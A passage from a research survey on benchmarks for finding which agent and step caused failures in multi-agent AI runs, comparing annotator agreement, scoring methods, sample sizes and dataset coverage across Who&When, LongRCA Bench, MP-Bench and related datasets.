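Deshpande and colleagues argue that manual analysis of traces does not scale, and a simple projection supports them. The largest dataset in Zhang, Feng and colleagues' comparison of failure benchmarks is Who&When Pro, with 12,326 runs. Its makers placed the errors deliberately, and people reviewed only 100 of the runs. Suppose a research group wanted the same number of natural failures, with three people spending half an hour on each:

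12,326 runs × 3 annotators × 0.5 hours ≈ 18,500 hours

That is about ten years of full-time work for one person, without any time for recruitment, discussion or quality control.

The 18,500-hour total depends heavily on the assumed time per run and number of annotators. The runs in Who&When Pro average only 7.5 steps, and the MP-Bench annotators needed 14 minutes for runs of about that length. At their pace, the total falls to around 8,600 hours. Half an hour is more realistic for runs like Magentic-One's, which developers also need more help with. Keeping the half hour but using a single annotator per run would reduce the total to about 6,200 hours.

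LongRCA Bench is the best evidence that people can label more and longer runs by hand than the early datasets suggested. It has six times as many runs as Who&When, and they are on average seven times as long. By the estimate above, the two stages took the students about 960 hours, or 44 hours each. Many university groups could manage that, since it is only a little over a working week per student. Li and colleagues' collection of coding runs is even larger, at 3,326 runs after filtering, although it includes successful runs as well as failures. People can therefore label a few thousand runs by hand, but tens of thousands would require a budget that none of these projects seems to have had.

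Both groups saved effort mainly by having few runs labelled more than once. In the main stage of LongRCA Bench, 747 of the 1,041 runs (72%) had one annotator, 286 had two and eight had three. Li and colleagues had a second person label 15% of their runs. Having three people label every LongRCA Bench run would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly twice what the students spent. The extra readings might well have changed many labels, since pairs of students who labelled the same run chose the same step only 40% of the time.

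## How often annotators disagree, and what that does to scores

Two students who labelled the same LongRCA Bench run usually chose different steps, but other projects report much better agreement. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin et al., 2026) reports the highest figure for step labels, a kappa of 0.91. Its dataset, TrajErrBench, contains failed single-agent runs, 400 on customer-service tasks and 86 on programming tasks.

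| Dataset | Separate readings | What annotators chose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | One per run | One agent and one step | No figure for the whole dataset; annotators doubted 15–30% of their own labels |
| TraceElephant | Three annotators, number of shared runs unreported | One agent and one step | Alpha 0.72 for agents, 0.64 for steps |
| LongRCA Bench | 310 pairs of labels on 294 runs | One role and one step | 66.1% for roles, 40.3% for exact steps |
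| MP-Bench | Three per run | Every faulty step | Of the steps anyone marked, 16.2% had three marks, 27.8% had two and 56.1% had one |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | Three per run | One step | Kappa 0.91 |
| TrajErrBench, programming | Three per run | One step | Kappa 0.67 |
| MAST | Three annotators, five runs per round | Which of 14 failure categories occur | Kappa 0.88 |

Much of the spread in the last column comes from what each group of researchers asked annotators to do and which runs the researchers counted afterwards, so the column is not a ranking of annotators.

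### Agreement on one agent and one step

For LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared students' labels on the 294 main-stage runs that had more than one student, before experts settled any disagreements. The students named the same role in 66.1% of the 310 pairs of labels and exactly the same step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their steps were more than 20 apart.

The figure for roles slightly overstates how well the students agree, because a few roles get most of the blame. If these runs resemble the benchmark as a whole, two students would name the same role by chance about 30% of the time, and kappa would be roughly 0.51. They would rarely name the same step by chance, so kappa for steps would be close to 0.40.

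Most pairs of students either found the same event or explained the failure quite differently. Pairs who blamed the same role chose the same step 59% of the time, compared with 3.8% for pairs who blamed different roles. When the roles differed, the median distance between the chosen steps was 42 steps.

Practice may have improved agreement. In the calibration stage, the same group of students agreed on the role in 53.7% of pairs and on the step in only 24.7%. The definition of the error did not change between the stages, so some of the early disagreement probably came from oversight rather than differences of opinion. However, the two stages used different runs, and the later ones may have been easier.

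Chen and colleagues report higher agreement for TraceElephant, with an alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, from labels that three annotators wrote before any discussion. These figures are hard to assess because Chen and colleagues don't say how many runs had more than one annotator or which version of alpha they used. They write that they distributed the runs evenly among the annotators, which sounds like one annotator per run, but alpha needs at least some runs with two. If their version treats every mismatch equally, 0.64 means that annotators chose the same step in about 64% of comparisons. A version that gives partial credit for nearby steps could reach 0.64 with fewer exact matches.

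Who&When has no comparable figure because only one annotator read each log in the first round. Zhang, Yin and colleagues do chart how often the experts disagreed when voting on one another's doubtful labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take Who&When's average initial disagreement to be about 20%. The votes covered only the doubtful labels, but this is not clear from the chart's caption, which refers only to "initial disagreement rates between annotators". A rate of 20% among those labels would amount to between 3% and 6% of the whole dataset, and it would not show how often a second expert, reading from scratch, would have rejected a label that the first was sure of.

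### How the design changes the figure

In MP-Bench, all three annotators marked only 16.2% of the steps that any of them marked. This looks like the worst agreement, but In and colleagues had them mark every faulty step, and the percentage excludes steps that no one marked. If three annotators read a 33-step run, all mark the same obvious error, and each marks a different debatable step, they agree on 30 of the 33 steps but on only one of the four marked steps.

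It is fairer to compare MP-Bench with the other datasets by how often one annotator confirms another. The published shares imply that when one MP-Bench annotator marked a step, a given colleague also marked it about 48% of the time. That is slightly better than the 40.3% for exact steps in LongRCA Bench, but the MP-Bench runs are shorter, and annotators who each mark several steps are more likely to overlap by chance.

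In and colleagues also asked their annotators a different question. Their written instructions were to mark each action as correct or incorrect, not to decide whether it caused the failure. Two people can agree on what made a run fail and still disagree about whether a redundant search along the way was incorrect.

Qi and colleagues also measured agreement, in a pilot study of 50 failed runs, 20 of them from Who&When. Annotators had to cite evidence for every mistake they marked, and kappa was 0.538. They then judged whether each mistake was repaired by the agent, persisted to the end, or made no difference, and kappa was only 0.378. The lower figure is worrying because most definitions of the error to be labelled depend on that judgement. It is also slightly puzzling, because Qi and colleagues say they kept only unanimous judgements, yet all 331 mistakes in the analysis have one.

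Annotators for TrajErrBench itself had more help. They saw the original benchmark's account of the failure, such as the tests a program had failed, and draft labels from three language models. The failure details should make the labels better informed. The drafts are riskier because three people who see the same plausible suggestion may all accept it, which raises agreement even if the suggestion is wrong. The final labels often differed from each model's drafts, so the annotators did not just copy one model, but nobody knows how well they would have agreed without the drafts.

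Agreement also depends on the task. In some customer-service failures, the agent breaks an explicit rule. In one run, an airline's agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's policy requires the same cabin for every flight in a reservation. Anyone who has read the policy can point to that step. Kappa was 0.67 for the programming runs, which are four times as long on average and where it can be much less clear which of many edits led to the wrong result.

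Even 0.67 is too high as a measure of how well people agree on programming runs. Qi and colleagues started with 110 of them, kept the 86 on which at least two of the three annotators chose the same step, and calculated agreement on those 86. Every run that counted therefore had at least one agreeing pair out of three. Across the 86 runs, 66.7% of pairs agreed. The 24 discarded runs had no agreeing pairs at all, so the figure for the full set is

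86 × 66.7% / 110 ≈ 52%

The 0.88 for MAST measures a different kind of agreement. Cemri and colleagues asked three annotators which failure categories occurred in a run, so two people could agree that verification was incomplete without agreeing where. In the first round, on five runs, kappa was 0.24. The annotators then redefined, split, merged and dropped categories until they agreed about those runs. They tested the revised categories on five new runs per round, and kappa was 0.92 and then 0.84. The 0.88 matches the average of these two later rounds and apparently leaves out the first. On two systems that were not used to develop the categories, kappa was 0.79.

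Testing on fresh runs was right, even if ten is a small sample. The jump from 0.24 also shows how much of the initial disagreement came from loose definitions. But categories are not always easier to agree on than steps. In TrajErrBench, annotators also recorded what each error contradicted, such as the task instructions or an earlier observation, and kappa for this was only 0.41 on the customer-service runs and 0.38 on the programming runs.

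### A second look at 29 Who&When labels

Ma and colleagues re-examined the Who&When labels after finding that LLM judges still missed most of them, even with better prompts. They reviewed 29 Magentic-One runs on GAIA questions and excluded one more because its question had two possible interpretations. They considered 14 of the 29 labels uncertain, for three reasons that sometimes overlapped.

In nine runs, the agents made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In one of these runs, they tried four times to find a picture in a NASA archive. The Who&When label is step 32, in the first attempt, where the browsing agent does not scroll to the bottom of the page as instructed. In the second attempt, the agents try the archive's calendar and get stuck there. The run ends at step 92, when a content filter blocks a call to the language model. A developer could reasonably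 want to know about any of these three failures.

In five runs, more than one agent could be at fault. In the second attempt of the NASA run, for example, the orchestrator tells the browsing agent to click a control that does not exist. The browsing agent clicks something unrelated instead of reporting that the control is missing.

Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step in seven runs. In one of these runs, the label is step 3. This is apparently the run whose label Barke and colleagues changed to step 33. Ma and colleagues noted possible errors later in that run, at step 24, where an agent cannot open a PDF, and at steps 30 to 32, where the orchestrator requests a paper that nobody has downloaded.

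Their notes also suggest that the Who&When experts treated similar events differently. In five runs, the experts labelled the step where a content filter blocked a model call. In seven other runs with the same kind of error, they labelled a different step, and in five of those seven Ma and colleagues could see no obvious error at the labelled step. The experts may have had reasons for choosing the earlier steps that a later reader missed. If not, the dataset contains two conventions for labelling the same event, and a judge has no basis for choosing between them.

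Ma and colleagues then compared how well two models matched the certain and uncertain labels. They ran each model three times on every log.

| Judge | Step accuracy, 14 uncertain labels | Step accuracy, 15 certain labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 44% |

One sentence in the paper's appendix reverses this, with better agreement on the uncertain labels. This is presumably a mistake, since it contradicts both the percentages and the paper's argument.

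For GPT-5, the percentages correspond to 3 correct answers out of 42 and 24 out of 45. Doubtful labels may not account for all of this large difference. The five runs labelled at a content-filter error are all in the certain group, and an error message is presumably easy for a judge to spot. The uncertain group contains the runs with many attempts, some around 130 steps long, and judges tend to do worse on long runs even when the label is sound. Ma and colleagues also began by comparing the models' answers with the labels. They describe their review as independent, but if the reviewers knew which labels the models had missed, they may have been more inclined to doubt those labels.

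Even on the labels that were certain, GPT-5 was wrong almost half the time, so cleaning up the labels would have raised its score considerably but would not have made it a reliable judge.

### One answer, a near miss or several answers

Researchers disagree about how to handle conflicting labels. For Who&When and TraceElephant, annotators discussed doubtful runs until everyone agreed. Discussion can bring out evidence that one annotator missed, and it produces an answer key that is easy to score against. But because the discussion continues until everyone agrees, their agreement is not evidence that the labels are right. Annotators may give way to a confident colleague or get tired of a long log. The labels that Ma and colleagues questioned had already gone through all three rounds of checking.

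Discarding the runs on which annotators cannot agree leaves more reliable reference labels, but Qi and colleagues lost 22% of their programming runs this way. Those runs are likely to be among the hardest to diagnose, where developers most need help.

Scoring with a tolerance keeps the runs and accepts answers within a set number of steps of the label. This is a poor fit for LongRCA Bench, where annotators often point to different parts of the log. Only 31 of the 185 pairs that chose different steps were within five steps of each other, so a five-step tolerance raises agreement from 40.3% to just 50.3%. A 20-step tolerance raises it to 61.9%, but it also accepts a judge's answer anywhere in a 41-step window, which is more than a quarter of an average run. Tolerance is better suited to differences in how finely a log is divided into steps, as in the travel-planning run where a single output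 takes up five steps.

In and colleagues want to keep every annotator's answer. They argue that annotators have different successful runs in mind, so discussion cannot reveal a single correct answer. Ma and colleagues also reject the single label, but they would instead change the suspected step and rerun the system to see whether the repair works.

Keeping several labels per run would suit many of the runs that Ma and colleagues reviewed. A run with four attempts could have a label for each attempt, and a run with a bad instruction followed by a bad response could have a label for each of those steps. Keeping several labels would not help where the labelled step contains no error.

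### How MP-Bench scores a ranking

With several labels per run, exact step accuracy no longer works as a score, so In and colleagues compare rankings based on how many annotators marked each step. Suppose that in the headcount run, all three annotators mark step 2 (the false year), two mark step 3 (the approval without opening the source) and one marks step 0 (the vague instruction). The annotators' ranking is then 2, 3, 0.

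The judge's ranking comes from repeated attempts. In and colleagues normally run a judge three times on each log, let it name as many errors as it likes, and order the steps by how many times it named them. They compare the two rankings using normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a common measure for search engines, which gives more credit for putting important items near the top:

DCG = sum over ranks *i* of gain(step at rank *i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

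nDCG = DCG of the judge's ranking / DCG of the annotators' ranking

If the gain is the number of annotators who marked a step, step 2 has a gain of 3, step 3 has a gain of 2 and step 0 has a gain of 1. The annotators' ranking (2, 3, 0) has a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76. A judge that swaps the first two steps (3, 2, 0) has a DCG of 2/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.39. Its nDCG is 4.39 / 4.76 = 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. Under exact scoring, with step 2 as the only correct answer, a judge that answered "step 3" would score 0.

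A bad first choice also doesn't lower the score very much. If the judge lists step 1 first, which nobody marked, and then steps 2 and 3, its nDCG is still 0.61.

In and colleagues also report a version of the score with exponential gains, which gives extra weight to steps that many annotators marked. When only the first five places were counted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best single model, with 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on the shorter CaptainAgent runs. A random ranking scored 0.13 and 0.31. Pooling one answer each from three different models raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82.

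These scores are well above chance, but 0.44 is not a strong result. If the exponential gain is 2^votes − 1, a judge would score 0.47 by ranking step 2 of the headcount run second and getting nothing else right.

Most judges also did better with ten attempts than with three. This may be because the variety in a model's answers reflects the different perspectives that people bring, as In and colleagues believe. But averaging over more attempts helps any judge whose answers are partly random, even when only one step is right, and this simpler explanation fits the improvement equally well.

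### Single labels and low scores

In and colleagues then claim that models only seemed bad at finding errors because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer. Their experiments do not establish this, because they compare nDCG on MP-Bench with exact step accuracy on Who&When, so the runs, the models, the number of attempts and the measure all change along with the labels. In the headcount example, changing the measure alone raises the penalty for the same mistake from 8% of the judge's score to all of it.

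A direct test would score one set of answers twice on the same runs, first against a single label and then against all the labels. In and colleagues have the data for this but report no exact step accuracy on MP-Bench.

Ma and colleagues found that some of the low scores came from how the prompt presented the logs. The original Who&When prompt did not number the steps, so a judge had to count them. GPT-4o named a step beyond the end of the log in 13.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 20.6% of the shorter runs. Numbering the steps raised its accuracy from 6.0% to 20.7% on the Magentic-One runs and from 15.3% to 40.5% on the shorter ones, with the same labels. The MP-Bench prompt describes the log as a list of numbered steps, so its judges probably did not have to count.

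Telling the judge what instructions the annotators had followed made less difference. Accuracy rose slightly on the Magentic-One runs, to 23.6%, but fell to 35.5% on the shorter ones. A mismatch between the judge's instructions and the annotators' therefore explains little of the original result.

Newer models have done better still on the single labels of Who&When, scoring far above chance in tests by Zheng, Wu and colleagues. Doubtful labels probably lower scores, as the review by Ma and colleagues suggests. But they cannot be the main reason early judges scored close to chance, because later judges scored much higher on the same labels.

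### Comparing judges when labels are doubtful

If people match each other's labels only 40% of the time, a judge should be compared with that rate rather than with 100%. Zhang, Feng and colleagues developed a method called RCTA, which collects candidate errors from a long log and then checks whether each one came from an earlier instruction. On the 294 LongRCA Bench runs with several labels, RCTA chose the same step as a randomly chosen student 23.5% of the time on average, while two students chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs. RCTA is clearly worse than a student at this, but the gap is 16.8 percentage points, much smaller than the 76.5 points between its score and 100%.

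A simple model gives an idea of how accurate each student was. Suppose every run has one right answer, each student finds it with probability *p*, and students who are wrong never choose the same step. Then two students agree with probability *p*², and

*p* = √0.403 ≈ 0.63

In that case, a judge that was always right would score only 63% against one student's labels. The model is crude, because some runs have more than one defensible answer and students can make the same mistake. The final labels are probably better than this, since experts reviewed the disagreements, but Zhang, Feng and colleagues note that agreement does not measure how accurate those labels are.

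Random labelling errors do less harm when the aim is to rank two judges. If 63% of the labels are right and neither judge ever matches a wrong one, true accuracies of 50% and 40% appear as about 32% and 25%. The better judge still scores higher, but the smaller gap takes more runs to detect. Errors that favour one judge are more dangerous. The three models that wrote drafts for TrajErrBench are also among the judges that Qi and colleagues tested on it, and any draft that swayed the annotators could have raised the score of the model that wrote it.

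Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested whether their ranking of methods depended on whose labels they used. For each of the 294 runs, they picked one student's label at random, scored six methods against the resulting key, and repeated this 10,000 times. When scored on exact steps, RCTA came first in every draw, and its lead over the next best method was between 3.1 and 8.8 percentage points in 95% of draws. With a tolerance of five steps, it came first in 99.68% of draws. The order of all six methods stayed the same in 98% of draws for exact steps and 72% with the tolerance.

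This is good evidence that RCTA's first place does not depend on a lucky choice of annotator. But the draws only reshuffle existing labels, and nearly all of these runs have only two each. A different sample of runs could also change the result, since RCTA matched the final labels 64 times and the runner-up 50 times. RCTA's lead is wider on the full benchmark, at 24.1% to 13.2%.

The draws also cannot show whether RCTA would lead under another definition of the error. All the students followed the same rules for faulty instructions, and RCTA applies those rules in its final stage, which gives it an advantage in every draw. Its results are more mixed on Who&When, which uses different rules. RCTA again had the best exact step accuracy, at 41.8% compared with 36.4% for the next best method, but with a tolerance of five steps it scored lower than a plain prompt that gave the model the whole log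 at once.

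## What the hand-labelled datasets contain and leave out

RCTA came first on every measure on LongRCA Bench, but not on Who&When. The labelling rules could be one reason, but the two datasets also have different agents and tasks, and runs of very different lengths. Any judge's score depends partly on which failures the researchers happened to collect.

The table covers nine datasets in which people labelled or reviewed every failed run, followed by MAST, where most labels come from a language model. Only AgentErrorBench is new here. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks with human labels. AgentErrorBench's 200 runs come from household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and GAIA. The table omits Li and colleagues' coding runs, which include both failures and successes.

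| Dataset | Runs | Systems | Tasks | Labels | Mean steps | Multi-agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | CaptainAgent, Magentic-One | GAIA, AssistantBench | One agent and one step | 22 | Yes |
| TRAIL | 148 | OpenDeepResearch, one coding agent | GAIA, SWE-Bench Lite | Every error, with its category | 13 log entries | GAIA runs only |
| AgentRx | 170 | Flash, Magentic-One, a retail agent, systems from MAST and Who&When | Cloud incidents, web, retail, coding, maths | Critical step and its category | Medians of 3 to 36 | All but 39 runs |
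| TraceElephant | 220 | CaptainAgent, Magentic-One, SWE-Agent | GAIA, AssistantBench, SWE-Bench | One component and one step | Not reported | 176 runs |
| MP-Bench | 289 | CaptainAgent, Magentic-One | GAIA, AssistantBench | Every faulty step, from three people | 23 | Yes |
| AgentErrorBench | 200 | Single agents | ALFWorld, WebShop, GAIA | One step | 50 | No |
| TrajErrBench | 486 | Single agents | Customer service, SWE-Bench Pro | One step | 45 | No |
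| *Failure as a Process* | 1,184 failed | Three coding agents, seven models | Terminal-Bench | Decisive error, lock-in, first sign | 42 | No |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Four kinds of team | Travel, web, coding, terminal, services | One role and one step | 156 | Yes |
| MAST | 1,642 | Seven systems | Coding, maths, general questions | Failure categories for the whole run | Not reported | Yes |

Run lengths are only roughly comparable. In AgentRx, the median run of Flash, a system for diagnosing faults in cloud services, has three steps, but each step contains about eight smaller ones.

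The first nine datasets add up to 4,021 runs. Nearly half come from agents working alone, even without counting TRAIL's coding runs. A single-agent run can test whether a judge finds the right step, but not whether it can tell one agent's bad instruction from another agent's bad response. Chen and colleagues include 44 runs by SWE-Agent, a single coding agent, and treat its planning, orchestration and tool-use modules as separate components. This shows a developer which component to repair, but it does not test how judges handle misunderstandings between agents.

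Some runs also appear in more than one dataset. AgentRx (Barke et al.) took 44 Magentic-One runs from Who&When, then sampled five runs from each of nine task domains, seven in MAST and two in Who&When. More than half of AgentRx therefore consists of older runs with new labels. Its only new multi-agent runs are the 42 from Flash.

Cemri and colleagues report 1,642 traces in MAST. People marked the failure categories in 210 of them, 30 from each system, and a model labelled the rest. Only 21 traces have labels from three experts.

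For TRAIL's coding tasks, Deshpande and colleagues limited the length of the agent's output and used the prompt to force it to explore, partly to bring out more errors. The agent made the mistakes itself, but it might have made different ones without those constraints.

### The same two systems

Three of the datasets look like independent evidence about multi-agent failures, but they draw on almost the same material.

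| Dataset | CaptainAgent runs | Magentic-One runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 126 | 58 | 0 |
| MP-Bench | 120 | 169 | 0 |
| TraceElephant | 85 | 91 | 44 |

CaptainAgent and Magentic-One produced 649 of these 693 runs, all on questions from GAIA or AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks.

The number of systems in Who&When can overstate their variety. Of the 127 that Zhang, Yin and colleagues count, 126 are teams that CaptainAgent assembled, one for each question. The agents' names, prompts and tools differ from team to team, but the same algorithm designed every team, and every agent ran on the same 2024 version of GPT-4o. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) nonetheless calls these teams "126 diverse architectures". MP-Bench's 121 configurations are likewise 120 CaptainAgent teams plus Magentic-One.

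The questions probably overlap a good deal as well. Zhang, Yin and colleagues used the validation sets of GAIA and AssistantBench, and GAIA's has only 165 questions. Chen and colleagues ran CaptainAgent on GAIA 126 times and Magentic-One 119 times. A judge developed on Who&When and tested on TraceElephant would be tested on the same orchestrator and specialists, and perhaps often on the same questions. A good score would show that the judge can handle new runs of familiar systems, but it would be weak evidence that the judge can handle an unfamiliar system.

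More runs of the same systems may also add few new kinds of failure. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within a fixed system are often limited and recurring. If so, another hundred Magentic-One runs would mostly repeat failures that annotators had already seen.

The failure categories in AgentRx suggest what a narrow choice of systems can miss. Barke and colleagues traced 13 of the 39 retail failures and eight of the 42 Flash failures to requests that lacked necessary information, but none of the 44 Magentic-One failures had this cause. A safety policy or access restriction blocked the agents in nine of the Magentic-One runs, but in none of the retail or Flash runs. Testing a judge only on these Magentic-One runs would therefore not show whether it can recognise when a user has left out necessary information.

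### LongRCA Bench is broader but lopsided

LongRCA Bench is the clearest improvement on this. It has five task sources, four kinds of team and three underlying models, and its runs are much longer. Half the runs continue for at least 48 steps after the labelled error, and 28.4% continue for more than 100. These long gaps make it a better test of whether a judge can trace a failure to a distant cause.

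However, its sources vary greatly in size. TravelPlanner, in which agents plan trips within a budget and other constraints, supplies 685 of the 1,140 runs. The last column gives the share of runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the responsible role after reading the whole log in one prompt.

| Source | Runs | Team | Mean steps | Role accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 685 | Magentic-One group chat with travel specialists | 166 | 7.2% |
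| WebArena Verified | 177 | Planner, web surfer, critic | 59 | 41.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 128 | Diagnosis, execution and verification agents | 287 | 47.7% |
| VitaBench | 108 | Action expert and computer terminal | 55 | 82.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 42 | Diagnosis, execution and verification agents | 272 | 61.9% |

Over all 1,140 runs, this judge named the right role 26.2% of the time, a figure that mostly reflects its performance on travel planning. Its accuracy is 48.2% if the five sources count equally. RCTA's step accuracy changes less with equal weighting, from 24.1% to 28.3%. Zhang, Feng and colleagues also provide a smaller subset, LongRCA-Mini, with 40 runs from each source for preliminary comparisons. They advise using the full benchmark for close comparisons and for claims about a single source.

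The score on VitaBench is probably high because there are few roles to choose from. The 108 runs pair an expert with a terminal, which is barely a team, so they provide little evidence about coordination.

The TravelPlanner runs use new specialist agents, but these are also coordinated by Magentic-One's group-chat design. Together with the Magentic-One runs in Who&When, MP-Bench and TraceElephant, they bring the number of runs built around Magentic-One to 1,003, about half of the distinct multi-agent runs in the nine datasets.

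The mix of models makes it hard to explain differences between sources. MiniMax-M2.5 generated every run from SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2 and WebArena Verified, while only TravelPlanner and VitaBench have runs from all three models. If a judge does badly on the web tasks, the cause could be the tasks, the team or MiniMax-M2.5's behaviour.

### Comparing judges on 58 runs

Researchers often report results separately for the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When because these are longer and more realistic than the others. With only 58 runs, each one changes a score by 1.7 percentage points. When Qi and colleagues tested seven models and four methods that were more elaborate on these runs, the weakest found 7 of the labelled steps and the strongest found 16.

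A confidence interval shows how much such a score could owe to the choice of runs. One common version, the Wilson interval, works well for small samples:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Qwen3-235B found 10 of the 58 steps, or 17.2%, which gives an interval of about 10% to 29%. A judge that found five, or 8.6%, would have an interval of about 4% to 19%. The two intervals overlap considerably even though one score is twice the other.

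Both judges read the same runs, so overlap does not quite settle whether one is better. A paired test looks only at the runs where exactly one judge was right. In the most favourable case for the better judge, it finds all five steps that the other found, plus five more. If the judges were equally good, a five-to-nil split in either direction would still occur by chance 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6% of the time. That just misses the usual 5% threshold, and the evidence would be weaker if the better judge missed any step that the other found.

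Larger gaps can be convincing even with 58 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 found 16 steps and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found seven. Their intervals, 18% to 40% and 6% to 23%, also overlap. But if Opus found all seven of Sonnet's steps and nine more, two equally accurate models would split those nine disagreements so unevenly only 0.4% of the time. The published totals do not show how the two models' correct answers overlapped, so this test requires the individual predictions.

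Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured the effect of sample size using predictions from six methods on all 1,140 runs. They drew 10,000 random samples at each of several sizes and compared the scores on the samples with the full scores. With 75 runs, the most unstable score was off by at least 10.5 points in one sample out of 20. With 200 runs, it was off by at least 5.4 points equally often, which is why LongRCA-Mini has 200. A gap of three or four points between two methods on a dataset the size of Who&When could easily come from the selection of runs.

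For *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues publish an interval with every difference between methods and don't declare a winner where the data don't support one. They also leave the 58 Magentic-One runs out of their test of finding the faulty step, because the format and typical length of those logs differ so much from those of the other 126. This avoids averaging two unlike groups, but it excludes the longer runs from the test.

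A dataset can also contain less independent evidence than its number of runs suggests. The 1,184 failures in *Failure as a Process* come from only 89 tasks, an average of 13 failures per task. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks for which they had runs from every combination of agent and model, which makes comparisons between the agents fair. But if most of the agents make the same mistake on a task, a judge that recognises that mistake can be right about many runs. A confidence interval for the judge's accuracy would be too narrow if it treated all 1,184 runs as independent.

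### Parallel work, crashes and specialised fields

These datasets largely leave out parallel work because researchers usually model a run as a series of turns. *MAESTRO* reports that running agents in parallel changes how they coordinate and fail, as well as how fast they work.

Suppose two searchers in the headcount example work at the same time and write to a shared file. One saves the correct 2023 figure. The other, which was asked for the 2022 figure as a comparison, overwrites it a moment later. Neither searcher has made an obvious mistake, and the run might have succeeded if they had saved in a different order. A numbered list of steps can show which result arrived last, but not that the two agents were working at the same time without seeing each other's results. OpenTelemetry, the logging format used for TRAIL, can record this because it gives every entry a start and an end time.

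The datasets also leave out most crashes. Of the 5,040 runs that *Failure as a Process* could have included, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of the surrounding infrastructure. Zhao and colleagues excluded these runs because they wanted to study the agents' behaviour. Zhang, Feng and colleagues likewise excluded infrastructure failures from LongRCA Bench. Both choices make sense for their purposes, and a crash is often easier to diagnose than a wrong answer, but developers still have to deal with crashes, especially when agents run on several machines. In one framework that *MAESTRO* covers, a full disk on the controlling machine caused failures.

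In and colleagues acknowledge that MP-Bench covers only general-purpose assistant tasks, and suggest adding scientific research, software engineering and creative work. Other datasets already cover programming quite well. The best example of a specialised field is the set of Flash runs in AgentRx, in which agents follow an engineer's troubleshooting guide for a live service. None of the nine datasets is devoted to medicine, law, finance or laboratory science. Annotators in those fields may need professional training to recognise errors, as well as the ability to read agent logs.

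Images, sound and video are also largely missing. GAIA includes questions with such files, but Deshpande and colleagues used only its text-only questions for TRAIL. An annotator can tell from a text log that an agent failed to open a recording, but needs to see a chart to tell that the agent misread it. CUAErrorBench, which *CatchBench* lists with 204 human-labelled runs, may fill part of this gap. Its name suggests that it covers computer-use agents, which often work from screenshots.

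### Older agents and newer judges

Most of the labelled failures come from models that developers have since replaced. Who&When includes GPT-4o runs, and Barke and colleagues also used GPT-4o for the retail runs in AgentRx. The TRAIL runs use o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. *Failure as a Process* covers a wider range of models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only in single-agent runs.

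LongRCA Bench has the most recent agents of the multi-agent datasets, running on MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used newer models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi-K2.5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, RCTA found the exact error step in 30% of the LongRCA-Mini runs.

A stronger model can probably find a weaker model's mistakes more easily than a developer's judge could find mistakes in practice. If the agents already run on the best model available, a judge using that model may overlook the same errors in the log that the agents overlooked while working. Newer models may also make fewer simple mistakes, such as clicking the wrong link, so a larger share of their mistakes would be subtle. The existing datasets can't show how large either effect is.

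### Errors in runs that succeed

Suppose the checker in the headcount run had opened the article, noticed the date and sent the searcher back for the right figure. The final answer would have been 4,600, and the run would not have entered any dataset of failures, even though the searcher had reported a false year. A developer might want to know about that mistake before the checker misses it in another run.

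*Failure as a Process* includes 610 successful runs, but these are from agents working alone. The main evidence on multi-agent systems comes from Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*. They studied what they call implicit failures, which are local errors that the agents corrected, worked around or carried forward, where no single error decided the outcome.

Huang and colleagues assembled 1,828 runs from nine combinations of system and benchmark. They took 1,048 from MAST, keeping only runs with a verifiable outcome, and added 780 of their own from web navigation and research tasks. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check every step for errors. It found at least one in 140 of the 258 successful runs (54.3%) and in 1,181 of the 1,570 failed runs (75.2%).

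Gemini made these labels, so their quality has to be judged from two checks. In the first, two people audited 45 of the runs. Both accepted 64 of the 73 errors Gemini had marked, and they did not both reject any. They also found 21 errors it had missed, although only five of these were found by both people independently. In the second check, three other models looked for errors in a separate sample of 90 runs. At most one of them supported about 31% of the errors Gemini had marked. The human audit suggests that Gemini missed more errors than it marked wrongly, while the comparison between models shows that many of the marked errors are open to dispute.

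The average also hides large differences between systems. Gemini marked 383 errors in 165 Magentic-One runs on GAIA but only one in 42 ChatDev runs on multiple-choice questions. All 223 runs of HyperAgent, a coding system, had failed, so none of them count towards the figure for successes. Another selection of systems could give a very different percentage.

Huang and colleagues also classified what happened to each error.

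| What happened to the error | In successful runs | In failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as a repeated or abandoned action | 77 (34%) | 1,037 (37%) |
| The same agent corrected it | 34 (15%) | 585 (21%) |
| The same agent found another way | 23 (10%) | 412 (15%) |
| The orchestrator changed course | 36 (16%) | 262 (9%) |
| Another agent repaired it | 4 (2%) | 38 (1%) |
| It was carried forward unrepaired | 51 (23%) | 485 (17%) |

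A third of the errors in successful runs were trivial, so 54.3% overstates how many successes contained something worth fixing. In one example, an agent deals with a cookie notice instead of going straight to the page it needs. The 51 unrepaired errors are more worrying, because the system accepted them and still produced the right answer, which it may not do on the next task.

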